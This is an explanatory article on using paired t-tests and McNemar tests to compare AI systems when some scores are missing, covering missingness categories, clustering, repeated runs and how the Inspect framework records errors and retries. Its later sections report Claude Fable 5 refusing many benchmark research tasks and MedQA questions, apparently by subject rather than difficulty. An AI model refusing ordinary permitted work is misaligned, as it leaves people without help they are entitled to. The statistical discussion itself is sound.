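# Comparing two AI systems when some scores are missing: is the paired t-test valid?

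## What does a paired t-test compare, and what makes its p-value valid?

A paired t-test checks whether two sets of measurements on the same objects, such as patients' blood pressure before and after a treatment, have the same mean. When researchers compare two AI systems, the objects are test items (questions or tasks), and the measurements are the two systems' scores on each item. The test calculates the difference between the two scores on each item and checks whether the average difference is further from zero than chance would usually put it.

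If a system refuses an item, a run crashes or a grader returns no verdict, that item has no score difference to average. Analysts often drop such items and run the test on the rest. Whether they can trust the resulting p-value depends on why the scores are missing. To see why, we first need to understand how the test works when every score is present.

### The setting and the statistic

Take a test set of n items and two fixed systems, A and B. "Fixed" means that nobody changes the models, prompts or tools while the test runs. Each system has a score from 0 to 1 on each item: Y_A for system A, Y_B for system B. On many tests the only possible scores are 1 (right) and 0 (wrong), while others give partial credit. The paired difference on an item is

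D = Y_A − Y_B

With right-or-wrong scores, D is 1 when only A is right, −1 when only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The mean of D over all n items, written D̄, equals A's mean score minus B's, so testing the mean difference also tests the gap between the two systems' overall scores.

A different set of n items would have given a somewhat different D̄. For that reason *evalci* (2026), the paper behind a software library of the same name, treats an evaluation as an experiment whose result is a noisy estimate, and warns that a two-point gap between models on a few thousand items is often within the noise. The t-test measures the noise by the standard error of D̄, which is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of D across the items. The test statistic is the ratio

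t = D̄ / (s/√n)

The null hypothesis is that D has mean zero in the population from which the items come. If that is true and n is large, t approximately follows a standard normal distribution. Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom makes a small correction for having estimated s. The two-sided p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a t at least as far from zero as the observed value. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this calculation for language models, but compares the ratio with the normal distribution and calls it a z-score. With 1,000 items the choice hardly matters, because the cutoff for p = 0.05 is 1.962 with the t distribution and 1.960 with the normal.

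### What "valid" means

A valid p-value has an exact definition, which Vexler (2020), in *Valid p-Values and Expectations of p-Values Revisited*, states as a condition on how often small values turn up. When the null hypothesis is true,

Pr(p ≤ α) ≤ α for every α between 0 and 1.

If the p-value is valid, someone who rejects the null hypothesis whenever p is at most 0.05 will reject a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time. This frequency, the Type I error rate, is taken over hypothetical repetitions in which we draw a new set of items, run both systems again, and recalculate p.

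Validity is therefore a property of the procedure, and a single p-value of 0.03 does not mean there is a 3% chance that the systems are equally good. Validity also limits only how often the procedure rejects a true null hypothesis, so a procedure that returned p = 1 for every data set would be valid but would never detect a difference. An analyst therefore also wants power, which is a good chance of rejecting a false null hypothesis.

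The null hypothesis can be true in many ways. Two systems can tie because they give the same answers throughout, or because each is right on 300 items that the other gets wrong. D has mean zero in both cases but a very different spread, and the p-value has to be valid in both. Vexler describes the conventional way to handle such an unknown quantity, which is to calculate p for each value it might have and keep the largest, but the result is often too large to be useful. The t-test instead estimates the spread from the data and scales the mean of D by it. This makes the p-value exactly valid if D follows a normal distribution. D cannot be normal when answers are scored right or wrong, so the test then relies on the central limit theorem, by which the mean of many independent draws is approximately normal even when the draws themselves are not. The p-value is then approximately valid, though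 the approximation can fail when there are few items or when items come in related groups.

### An example with every score present

Suppose that A and B each answer the same 1,000 items, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 640 | 120 | 760 |
| A wrong | 80 | 160 | 240 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

A scores 76% and B 72% on the 1,000 items. Only A is correct on 120 items and only B on 80, so the mean difference is (120 − 80)/1,000 = 0.04, or 4 points. D² is 1 on the 200 items where the systems disagree and 0 elsewhere, so the variance of D is (200 − 1,000 × 0.04²)/999, or about 0.199, and its standard deviation s is about 0.446. Dividing s by √1,000 gives a standard error of 0.0141. So t is about 2.84, p is about 0.005, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap is roughly 1.2 to 6.8 points.

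Other paired tests usually give similar results. McNemar's test, made for right-or-wrong scores, uses only the 200 disagreements. Its statistic is (120 − 80)²/200 = 8, which again corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares four such procedures on seven pairs of small open models that scored within two points of each other. The procedures agreed on six pairs. On the seventh, McNemar's test gave p = 0.049 and an exact version gave p = 0.054, so it should matter little whether a result falls just above or just below 0.05.

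Suppose the analyst has only the two averages and treats them as if they came from separate sets of items. The variance of A's scores is 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.1824, and that of B's is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016. The standard error of the gap is then √(0.384/1,000), or 0.0196, so z is about 2.04 and p is about 0.04. The gap is still 4 points, but the p-value is about nine times as large as in the paired test.

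### Why pairing helps

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates the benefit of pairing with exam scores. Suppose A scored 50% on this year's exam and B scored 60% on last year's. B may have had easier questions. If both had taken the same exam, that could not explain the ten-point difference, so the difference would be stronger evidence that B is better.

In symbols, the variance of a difference is

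Var(Y_A − Y_B) = Var(Y_A) + Var(Y_B) − 2 Cov(Y_A, Y_B)

and the unpaired calculation leaves out the last term. In the example the covariance is 0.640 − 0.76 × 0.72 = 0.0928. Subtracting it twice brings the variance down from 0.384 to 0.198, so an unpaired comparison would need more than 1,900 items for each system to be equally precise. Another way to see it is to ask what would have happened if A's successes had nothing to do with B's. With the same two averages, the systems would have disagreed on about 386 items instead of 200, and a margin of 40 is less impressive among 386 disagreements than among 200.

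The covariance comes from shared difficulty. Miller splits each score into an average for that system on that item and a random part, which exists because a language model can answer the same question differently on different tries. The random parts of two systems are unrelated, so pairing cannot cancel them. It cancels only the variation that arises because some items are easy for both systems and some hard for both. Miller expects even unrelated models to agree to some extent on which items are hard, and for that reason calls the reduction "free". (If two systems did have opposite strengths, pairing would make the standard error larger, and the larger figure would be the correct one.)

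How much this helps depends on the size of the random part. Wang measured both components on more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the random part is typically the larger one once the comparison is paired. Averaging several answers per item shrinks it. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, an unpaired comparison of two typical models needs a gap of about 11 points to reach p < 0.05. Pairing lowers this to about 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

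Pairing requires both scores on the same item, which is a drawback only when some scores are missing. If B crashes on an item that A answered, A's score still counts towards A's average, but there is no difference D for that item.

### Which items the conclusion covers

If each system in the example always gives the same answer when a question is repeated, there is no uncertainty about A's 40-item lead on these 1,000 items, so the p-value of 0.005 must be about something other than that lead.

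Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of items in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to them. The p-value of the paired t-test concerns generalized accuracy, because the standard error s/√n counts variation from item to item as noise, which makes sense only if the test could have included other items. For benchmark accuracy, the p-value is too large because the items are fixed. NIST's announcement of the report, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

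Generalized accuracy is usually the more useful measure, because people choose a system to answer questions they have not asked yet. Wang allows a few exceptions, such as a driving-theory test whose questions are all public, or a list of famous open problems. The weakness of generalized accuracy is that it refers to a population of items that Miller calls hypothetical, infinite and unseen. Benchmark builders seldom sample at random from any population. They write items, collect them from old exams or filter them from the web, so "similar items" means items that the same process would have produced. A conclusion about those items may not hold for the questions a company's customers ask.

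The test set must also be held out, meaning that neither system's developers trained or tuned it on these items. The t-test assumes that the systems were fixed before the items were sampled. If A's developers tried fifty prompts on the 1,000 items and kept the best, A's score on them will tend to be higher than its score on similar items, which makes D̄ too high. Even if the two systems are equally good in the population, p could then fall below α far more often than a fraction α of the time. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) shows the effect for a simple classifier. The goal was an error rate of at most 20%, with at most a 10% chance of missing that target. When the setting with the lowest error on the available data was chosen, the classifier missed the target on new data substantially more than 10% of the time. A selection rule that accounted for the uncertainty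 stayed within the 10% limit.

Public test items can also leak into training data accidentally. For this reason, NIST announced an evaluation programme in July 2026 that withholds its test data from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

### Missing scores and Rubin's three categories

For each item, R_A is 1 if system A has a score and 0 if that score is missing, and R_B is defined the same way for system B. An item is a complete pair, written C = 1, when R_A and R_B are both 1. X is whatever the analyst knows about every item regardless of the scores, such as its topic or prompt length. The theory treats a missing Y_A as a definite number that nobody observed, which is natural when the score is missing because of a crash and more debatable when it is missing because of a refusal.

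In 1976, the statistician Donald Rubin laid the basis for classifying missing data by what the missingness depends on. The modern scheme has three categories, with notoriously confusing names. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, found that later authors had used "missing at random" in at least two senses, often citing Rubin for a definition he had not given. Another of the three names, "missing completely at random", does not appear in his 1976 paper.

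Scores are missing completely at random (MCAR) if the chance that a score is missing does not depend on Y_A, Y_B or X. The missing scores are then a random subset of all the scores (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014, *What is the difference between missing completely at random*). For example, if an AI evaluation assigns its items at random to ten machines and one loses power before it starts, the scores for that machine's items are MCAR.

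Scores are missing at random (MAR) if the chance that they are missing depends only on things the analyst has observed. Despite the name, the missing scores may differ systematically from the rest, as long as the observed data fully account for the difference. For a pair of systems, the condition applies to each pattern of missing scores separately. The chance that only A has a score may depend on X and on A's score, but not on the score B would have had. The chance that neither has a score may depend only on X. This must hold for every pattern that could occur, not only the one that did. Seaman and colleagues call this stricter version "everywhere MAR". It is the relevant one here because whether a p-value is valid depends on how the test behaves over repeated test sets.

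A possible case of MAR comes from *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study in which language models graded the answers of an AI dental hygiene coach. One judge, Gemma-4-31B-it, returned no usable score for 137 of 8,400 gradings. A rerun with the randomness switched off produced the same gaps. They clustered in two of the seven metrics, correctness and completeness, and in longer prompts. Metric and prompt length are recorded for every grading. The scores are MAR if, for a given metric and prompt length, the judge fails to return a score equally often on good and bad answers. The clustering rules out MCAR, but it does not show whether this condition holds.

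Scores are missing not at random (MNAR) if the chance that a score is missing depends on its unseen value even after accounting for everything observed. For example, a system may get lost while working through a problem and hit the output length limit before it reaches an answer, so the score is missing because the system was failing. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), a study of AI preferences, could not score 158 of its 3,000 cells. One of its eight models, Hermes, hit the length limit on 32.4% of responses, while no other model exceeded 0.8%. The study concludes that the answers are not missing at random, but a concentration of missing answers in a few models only rules out data missing completely at random (MCAR), because which model was answering is observed. The missing scores are MNAR if, on the same questions, the responses that Hermes never finished would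 have differed from the ones it did finish.

Which category of missingness applies depends partly on which variables the analyst recorded. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines MAR relative to a chosen set of variables. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three levels of research work. Because of refusals, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scores on 63.3% of the data-preparation tasks, 56.9% of the analysis tasks and only 9.1% of the hypothesis-generation tasks. Most of the other models did worse on hypothesis generation than on data preparation. The missing scores might be MAR if the data set includes each task's level. Otherwise they are almost certainly MNAR, because a missing score is then more likely to be a low one and no recorded variable explains why.

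Observed data can show that scores are not missing completely at random (MCAR). They generally cannot distinguish scores missing at random (MAR) from scores missing not at random (MNAR), because the two differ only in whether missingness still depends on the missing values after accounting for the observed data. Indirect evidence sometimes helps. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Fable 5 refused or incorrectly answered 258 questions on the medical exam MedQA, and three other models all answered 215 of those correctly. Difficulty is therefore a poor explanation for most of the refusals, and the subject of the questions is a more likely one. We can only guess what Fable 5 would have scored on the questions it refused, but its 96.6% score on the questions it answered makes that guess fairly informed.

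## Is the test valid when every score is present?

A paired t-test can mislead even when no score is missing, and an analyst who overlooks this may wrongly blame missing data. With complete data, the p-value is approximately valid if the items are independent of one another (or come in groups that are), the paired difference D has a finite variance, and there are enough items for the mean of D to be roughly normal. The variance is always finite here because scores between 0 and 1 keep D between −1 and 1, but the other two conditions can fail.

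### How many items are enough?

The scores don't need to be normally distributed. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of √n(D̄ − μ), where μ is the true mean difference, approaches a normal distribution as n grows, whatever the shape of D's distribution. Dividing by the estimated standard deviation s instead of the true one gives the same limit.

The theorem does not specify how large n must be, which depends mainly on how lopsided D is. When scores are right-or-wrong and the two systems are equally accurate, items that only A gets right are as common in the population as items that only B gets right. D is then symmetric around zero, so its mean becomes roughly normal quickly as n grows.

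With partial credit, two systems can have the same true mean score even if one is slightly better on most items and much worse on a few. Suppose A beats B by 0.05 on 95% of items and loses by 0.95 on the other 5%. The true mean difference is zero, but about 36% of 20-item test sets will contain none of the items A loses. In those sets A leads by the same amount on every item, so s is zero and t is infinite. At the 5% level, the t-test still rejects this true null hypothesis about 12% of the time with 100 items and about 6% with 1,000.

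### What the small-sample simulations found

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against relying on the central limit theorem (CLT) when a language model evaluation has fewer than a few hundred items. They judged methods by coverage, which is how often an interval contains the true value. A 95% confidence interval should contain it in 95% of repetitions. Coverage also matters for p-values, because a test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis exactly when the matching 95% interval excludes zero.

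For paired comparisons, they drew each system's true accuracy at random between 0 and 100%, along with a correlation between the systems that was usually positive. They then drew two correlated normal numbers for each item, one per system, and counted an answer as right if its number was above zero. They simulated 200 test sets for each of 100 sets of true values, which gave 20,000 test sets at each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 items).

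With few items, CLT-based intervals contained the true gap far less often than they should have, as did bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the items. In the simpler problem of estimating one system's accuracy, 95% CLT intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 items.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran a larger set of simulations, some of them deliberately extreme. The coverage of 95% intervals for a paired difference was as follows:

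| Scores and method | 15 items | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong, bootstrap | 62.9% | 76.4% | 82.8% | 87.2% | 88.6% |
| Right or wrong, Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues | 98.6% | 98.0% | 97.3% | 96.4% | 95.7% |
| Right or wrong, Bonett–Price | 99.2% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Partial credit, t-interval | 94.9% | 95.0% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

The Bayesian method starts from a prior, a distribution over the two accuracies and their correlation before seeing the data. It draws 10,000 combinations from the prior and weights each by how probable it makes the observed counts (both right, only A right, only B right, both wrong). It then resamples the combinations by weight and takes the middle 95% of the gaps in accuracy. The share of resampled combinations in which A is more accurate estimates the probability that A is better, which a p-value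 cannot provide.

Bowyer and colleagues gave their method an advantage by using the distribution that generated the data as its prior. When they generated data from other distributions, the method's coverage still approached the target at least as quickly as the CLT intervals' coverage did. Arawjo found that the method deteriorates beyond about 125 items, perhaps because few of the 10,000 draws then fit the data well. Arawjo prefers the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one to each of the two disagreement counts and two to the number of items before applying the usual formula. It is faster to compute and had better worst-case coverage.

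### Why the p-value holds up better than the interval

The simulations of Bowyer and colleagues are less worrying for p-values than for intervals, because the validity of a p-value depends only on how the test behaves when the two accuracies are equal. The simulations used accuracies drawn at random, which are almost never equal and differ by 33 points on average. When the researchers fixed both accuracies at the same value, the paired CLT intervals and the Bayesian intervals had very similar coverage. The Bayesian method had a clear advantage only as the gap between the accuracies widened, when D is no longer symmetric.

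Arawjo measured the Type I error rate of the paired t-test. On simulated right-or-wrong scores, it was 1.9% with 20 items and 4.2% with 100, so the test was too cautious. This is expected when the two systems rarely disagree, because three or fewer disagreements cannot produce a significant result. On real benchmark scores, the rate rose from 3.7% with 20 items to 5.1% with 100. When scores allowed partial credit, it was about 5% at every sample size.

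In the worst settings the rate was between 8% and 10%, but each setting had only 300 simulations, and across hundreds of settings chance alone would produce a few rates that high. A more serious limitation is that all the ties were symmetric. In the simulated ties both systems' scores had the same distribution, and Arawjo created ties in the real data by randomly swapping the two systems' scores on each item. The good results for partial credit therefore do not extend to lopsided ties like the one above.

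Suppose that missing scores reduce a 200-item test to 120 complete pairs, and that the lost items are a random subset. For right-or-wrong scores, the p-value remains about as valid as before, since the Type I error rate is already close to 5% with 100 items. The test mainly loses power, because the standard error grows by a factor of √(200/120), or 1.29. If the systems disagree on 20% of items and truly differ by 4 points, as in the worked example, the chance of reaching p < 0.05 falls from about 25% to about 17%. A result of "no significant difference" is therefore even weaker evidence that the systems are equal than it was with 200 items.

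Real evaluations can lose more questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* tested four commercially hosted models on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Removing every question on which any model returned an error left only 1,350.

### McNemar's test for right-or-wrong scores

Let b be the number of items that only A gets right and c the number that only B gets right. If the systems are equally accurate, each disagreement is as likely to favour A as B, so b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. McNemar's test compares b with this expectation. Its usual large-sample version calculates

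χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and rejects at the 5% level if χ² exceeds 3.84.

The paired t-test uses the same information. For right-or-wrong scores on n items, a little algebra gives

t² = (n − 1)χ² / (n − χ²)

The two tests differ slightly because the t-test measures the spread of D around its observed mean, while McNemar's test measures it around zero, the mean under the null hypothesis. They nearly always agree on significance. With 100 items, a χ² exactly at its cutoff corresponds to a t of 1.988, just above the t cutoff of 1.984.

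When there are few disagreements, an analyst can calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly instead of using a normal approximation. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives the example of 21 children tested for over-reactive airways before and after a stem cell transplant. Eight children changed status, seven in one direction and one in the other. The normal approximation gives p = 0.034. The probability of one head or fewer in eight tosses is 9/256, and doubling it gives an exact p-value of 0.070.

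The exact test is conservative because the possible p-values are far apart when there are few disagreements. The mid-p test is a compromise that counts only half the probability of the observed outcome. In this example, subtracting 8/256, the probability of exactly one head, from the doubled figure gives 0.039.

Fagerland and colleagues calculated the Type I error rates of these versions at a nominal 5% level, in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The large-sample test's error rate exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios but never went above 5.4%. The exact test's rate averaged 2% and never went above 3.7%, so the test loses a good deal of power. The mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5%, and the test was almost as powerful as the large-sample test. Its error rate isn't guaranteed to stay below 5% in general, but the mid-p test is the best default of the three for small samples, and Arawjo also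 recommends it.

Software may use a different test. The *evalci* library uses the exact test when there are fewer than 25 disagreements and a large-sample test with a continuity correction otherwise. Fagerland and colleagues advise against both tests because they are so conservative. In the 200-item example, losing 80 pairs reduces the expected number of disagreements from 40 to 24, so missing scores could change which test the library runs.

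### A result on both sides of 0.05

Tests can disagree even on large samples. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, they disagreed on only one pair of models, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, compared on the 10,042 items of HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Gemma alone was right on 295 items and Llama alone on 249, a gap of 0.46 percentage points in accuracy. The gap is significant at the 5% level under the large-sample McNemar test (p = 0.049), the mid-p test and the paired t-test. It is not significant under the exact test (p = 0.054), and a bootstrap interval for the gap includes zero.

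No score was missing, and all these methods are reasonable. If one of the 295 items had gone to Llama instead, the large-sample p-value would have been 0.059. The study also estimates that a test would need about 20,000 items, twice as many as HellaSwag has, for an 80% chance of detecting a gap this small. An analyst should choose the test before seeing the results and report the p-value itself.

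### Items that come in groups

The independence condition fails when several questions concern the same passage, or when a test contains translations of one question into many languages. If A interprets a passage better than B, it will tend to score higher on all the questions about that passage. Ten such questions contain less information than ten unrelated ones, so the ordinary formula gives a standard error that is too small.

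Clustered standard errors correct for this. For a paired comparison, Miller gives a formula that amounts to

SE = (1/n) √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (D_i − D̄) )² )

The inner sum adds the deviations of D from its mean over the items in one group, c. The outer sum adds the squares of these totals over all groups. If the deviations within a group are unrelated, they tend to cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they have the same sign, the squared total is large and the standard error increases.

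Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated tests with 250 groups of questions. In three settings with increasingly strong clustering, the clustered standard error of a model's mean score averaged about 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 times the naive one. On real tests, Miller found ratios of 1.10 for RACE-H and 3.05 for DROP, which both have several questions about each passage, and 1.88 for MGSM, which has each mathematics problem in several languages.

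If the standard error of D̄ were too small by a factor of 1.4, 1.6 or 2.1, a nominal 5% test would reject a true null hypothesis about 16%, 22% or 35% of the time, respectively. But the published ratios are for a single model's score. The effect on a paired comparison can be smaller, because pairing cancels the difficulty that both systems share and leaves only variation in the gap between them.

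That variation can still be large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* grouped MMLU-Pro questions by their 14 subjects and examined the nine pairs of neighbours among the top ten models on a leaderboard. Accounting for this grouping multiplied the variance of the gap by 1.88 for the median pair, and the standard error by 1.37. It multiplied the variance by 31.5 for the models ranked fourth and fifth, because their 6.6-point gap came mostly from particular subjects.

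This correction is appropriate when a new version of the test would use new groups of items, as a new reading test would use new passages. If the new version would use the same 14 subjects, differences between subjects are not sampling noise, and treating them as noise makes the t-test too likely to miss a real difference.

With clustered items, the central limit theorem (CLT) also needs many groups, not just many items, so a test with 400 questions about 10 passages is a small sample. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, even the clustered CLT intervals had poor coverage on small datasets, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups reached its target coverage at every dataset size.

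### Repeated runs of the same item

Evaluators may run each item several times to average out the random part of the scores. They should then average each system's scores on an item, subtract the averages to get one D per item, and run the t-test on those differences. Treating every answer as a separate observation is wrong because answers to the same item are not independent. In the extreme case where both systems always repeat their answers, five runs give no more information than one, but pooling them shrinks the standard error by a factor of √5. A nominal 5% test would then reject a true null hypothesis about 38% of the time.

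Averaging over more runs per question reduces the variance only up to a limit. In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Compared with one run per question, two runs reduce the variance of the model's mean score by a third, and four runs reduce it by half. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

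The scores of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, can vary quite a lot between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The same agent's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they selected. The standard deviation between runs was more than 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness.

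This noise does not invalidate a paired t-test on single runs. Independent random variation on each of 500 tasks would produce a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and that variation is already part of the spread of D. The p-value therefore accounts for it, unlike a simple comparison of the two success rates. The test would not account for a disturbance that affected a whole run at once, such as a badly configured server.

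*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, which found that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. These figures match a calculation in which the only noise is variation between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so they apply only to performance on those 500 tasks. Showing that one agent is better on similar tasks in general also requires enough tasks, however many runs there are.

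### Comparing more than two systems

A valid p-value limits the risk of a false positive in one comparison. Four systems form six pairs, and the chance of at least one false positive across all six comparisons is higher. This chance is called the family-wise error rate. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good systems on 400 shared questions, and six uncorrected tests at the 5% level produced at least one false positive 19% of the time. The rate would have been 26% if the tests were independent, but it was lower because each system appears in three of the pairs, so the tests overlap.

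The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each of the six p-values must be below 0.0083 to count as significant, and this reduced the family-wise error rate in the simulation to 4.2%. Holm's method controls the family-wise error rate at the same level and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is not below its threshold. Another option is to start with a single test of whether all the models have the same mean, such as a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which had an error rate of 5.2%.

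The correction can change a ranking. When Mandujano Reyes compared six real models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 did after it. An analyst who tests many pairs and reports only the most striking one also needs a correction, even though the published result looks like a single comparison.

Checking the results repeatedly as items come in, and stopping once p falls below 0.05, causes the same problem, because the ordinary t-test assumes that the number of items does not depend on the scores. "Anytime-valid" tests allow an analyst to stop at any point. In simulations for *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, one such test kept false positives at about 4%, but it needed roughly twice as many items to detect a real difference.

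## How do scores go missing in AI evaluations?

An item passes through several systems before it receives a score, and any of them can fail. The evaluation software sends the prompt to the company that hosts the model, where a safety filter may block it before it reaches the model. A model that starts work may refuse to continue partway through, run out of time, or reach the limit on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it can write. AI agents usually work in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and memory limit, and containers sometimes crash. If the model does produce an answer, the scoring program may fail to find it in the text. On many tests, a second language model, called a grader or judge, then checks whether the answer is right, and its reply may be unreadable.

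When one of these failures occurs, the software may record a zero, an error or a blank, and which one it records determines whether the item stays in the average.

### How Inspect records a failure

Inspect is an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* describes three possible outcomes for an item. The scorer may return a verdict, which counts towards the system's accuracy. It may hit an error, which leaves the item without a score. Or it may finish without reaching a verdict, and Inspect then stores a blank and leaves it out of the average. A companion page, UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, covers failures that happen earlier, while the system is still working. The defaults are roughly as follows:

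| What goes wrong | What Inspect does by default |
|---|---|
| A filter or the model refuses, at the start or partway | Scores whatever the system produced, usually as 0 |
| The reply reaches the token limit before the answer | Gives 0 if the scorer finds no answer in the expected format |
| Time runs out | Records an error if the timeout raises one, and otherwise scores the partial work |
| The container dies or a call to the model fails for good | Records an error and no score |
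| The answer is not in the requested format | Gives 0 |
| The grader's verdict is unreadable | Stores a blank |
| The call to the grader fails for good | Records an error and no score |

Evaluations generally penalize a system for its own failures but not for failures in the evaluation process. For example, an unreadable answer from the system gets a zero, but if the grader's verdict is unreadable, the item is left out of the average.

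*Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up existing programs, follows a similar rule. It excludes runs interrupted by an external service failure but scores runs in which the agent itself used up the memory. Applying such a rule requires working out what caused the crash, which can be difficult when several projects share one machine. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) identified this kind of sharing as a source of trouble in its own logs.

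UK AISI illustrates the effect on accuracy with four items. The system answers the first correctly and the second incorrectly. The scorer hits an error on the third, and the grader's verdict on the fourth is unreadable. Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2, because only the first two items count. It also reports two scored items and one unscored item. The error appears only in the third item's record, so a reader who looks at the unscored count will think one score is missing instead of two.

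With the score_on_error option on, Inspect scores whatever the system had done before the error, which changes the result. If the third item had failed while the system was still working, and its work so far had been wrong, accuracy would be 1/3.

The example also assumes that the run continues after the error. By default, Inspect stops the evaluation at the first error, though an evaluator can choose to tolerate errors on, say, 10% of items. Another option, fail_on_refusal, treats refusals caught by a content filter as errors instead of scoring them as answers. When two laboratories test the same system in Inspect, one could therefore score a refusal as a failure while the other records the same refusal as a missing score.

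### Averaging repeated runs can hide a blank

When an item has several runs, Inspect by default averages only the runs that have scores. According to UK AISI, if a system answers an item correctly on one of two runs and the grader fails on the other, the item's score is 1.0, and Inspect counts one scored item and no unscored items.

In an extreme case, a system gets each of 100 items right on one run and wrong on the other, and the grader fails on every wrong answer. The system's accuracy should be 50%, but Inspect would report 100%, with all 100 items scored.

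Averaging can also hide the cause of a failure. Inspect can label an item "no answer" when the system refuses or returns nothing, but the default average converts that label to zero, so a refusal looks the same as a wrong answer. Inspect may also drop the recorded reason for a failure if the reason differs between runs. Each run's own record keeps these labels and reasons, so an analyst should count missing scores there before averaging. Otherwise an item can look like a complete pair even though half of its runs have no score.

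### Retries can favour one system

Retrying a failed run is harmless if the failure had nothing to do with the item or the answer. If a network connection drops, for example, the second attempt is as good a measurement as the first would have been.

Other failures can bias the scores. UK AISI warns that retries risk "distribution shift" and gives the example of an agent with a bug that only certain kinds of input trigger. Inspect would retry those inputs more often than others, giving the agent more chances to succeed on them.

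For example, suppose that systems A and B each succeed on 40% of attempts. B never crashes, but A crashes on a third of the attempts that would have failed anyway, which is 20% of all its attempts. If the evaluator retries every crash until A finishes, A's success rate becomes 0.40/0.80, or 50%, while B's stays at 40%. No score is missing, but the retries have in effect discarded some of A's failures, so A appears to be 10 percentage points better than B when the two are equally good.

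UK AISI recommends checking afterwards that the results for retried items do not differ significantly from the rest. This check is worthwhile, but a difference could also mean that the retried items were easier or harder to begin with. When each item has several runs, it is fairer to compare retried runs with error-free runs of the same item. Inspect records the errors that led to each retry, which helps with these checks.

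If a call to the grader fails and the evaluator has turned retries on, the evaluation software Inspect may rerun the whole item, so the system under test writes a new answer even though nothing was wrong with the old one. An unreadable verdict from the grader does not trigger a retry. Some agent tasks hang every time, so an evaluator can tell Inspect to close them as errors rather than risk retrying them forever. The log can then have the status "success" even though some items have no score.

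The research group Epoch AI encountered many such failures when it ran the same open models through different hosting companies. Some companies rejected requests because too many had arrived at once. Others returned empty or cut-off replies, or enforced a lower token limit than they advertised. A few replies exceeded the ten-minute time limit, and occasionally a model repeated part of its answer until it ran out of tokens. In that experiment, Epoch AI retried each item up to three times and scored any remaining service errors as failures, because the aim was to compare the hosts. For its public benchmark results, it makes sure in nearly all cases that no errors remain before it publishes a score. That policy is good for rejected requests but would be risky for endless repetition, because the model itself caused the repetition and a rerun gives it a second chance.

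### Refusals follow the subject of the task

Claude Fable 5 has no score on many of the research tasks in the DISCERN benchmark, which documents refusals in unusual detail. The model refused some of these tasks, and the researchers never ran others because the protocol included a stopping rule.

Huang and colleagues checked whether Fable 5 had avoided the harder tasks. They measured the difficulty of each data-preparation and analysis task by how far the eight other models fell short of full marks, from 0 if they all got full marks to 1 if they all got nothing. The average difficulty was 0.309 for refused tasks and 0.262 for answered ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.47). Fable 5 refused about half of the tasks in both the easiest fifth and the hardest fifth, and a smaller share of the tasks in between. Within the four scientific areas where it answered some tasks and refused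 others, the refused tasks were slightly easier on average.

The type of task was a much better guide to whether Fable 5 would refuse. Of 32 families of related tasks, it refused every task in 12, answered every task in 16 and gave a mixed response in the other 4. It refused all ten data-preparation tasks on protein stability and structure, on which the other models scored well, but answered all four tasks on linking predicted gene expression to disease, where the other models averaged only about a third of the marks.

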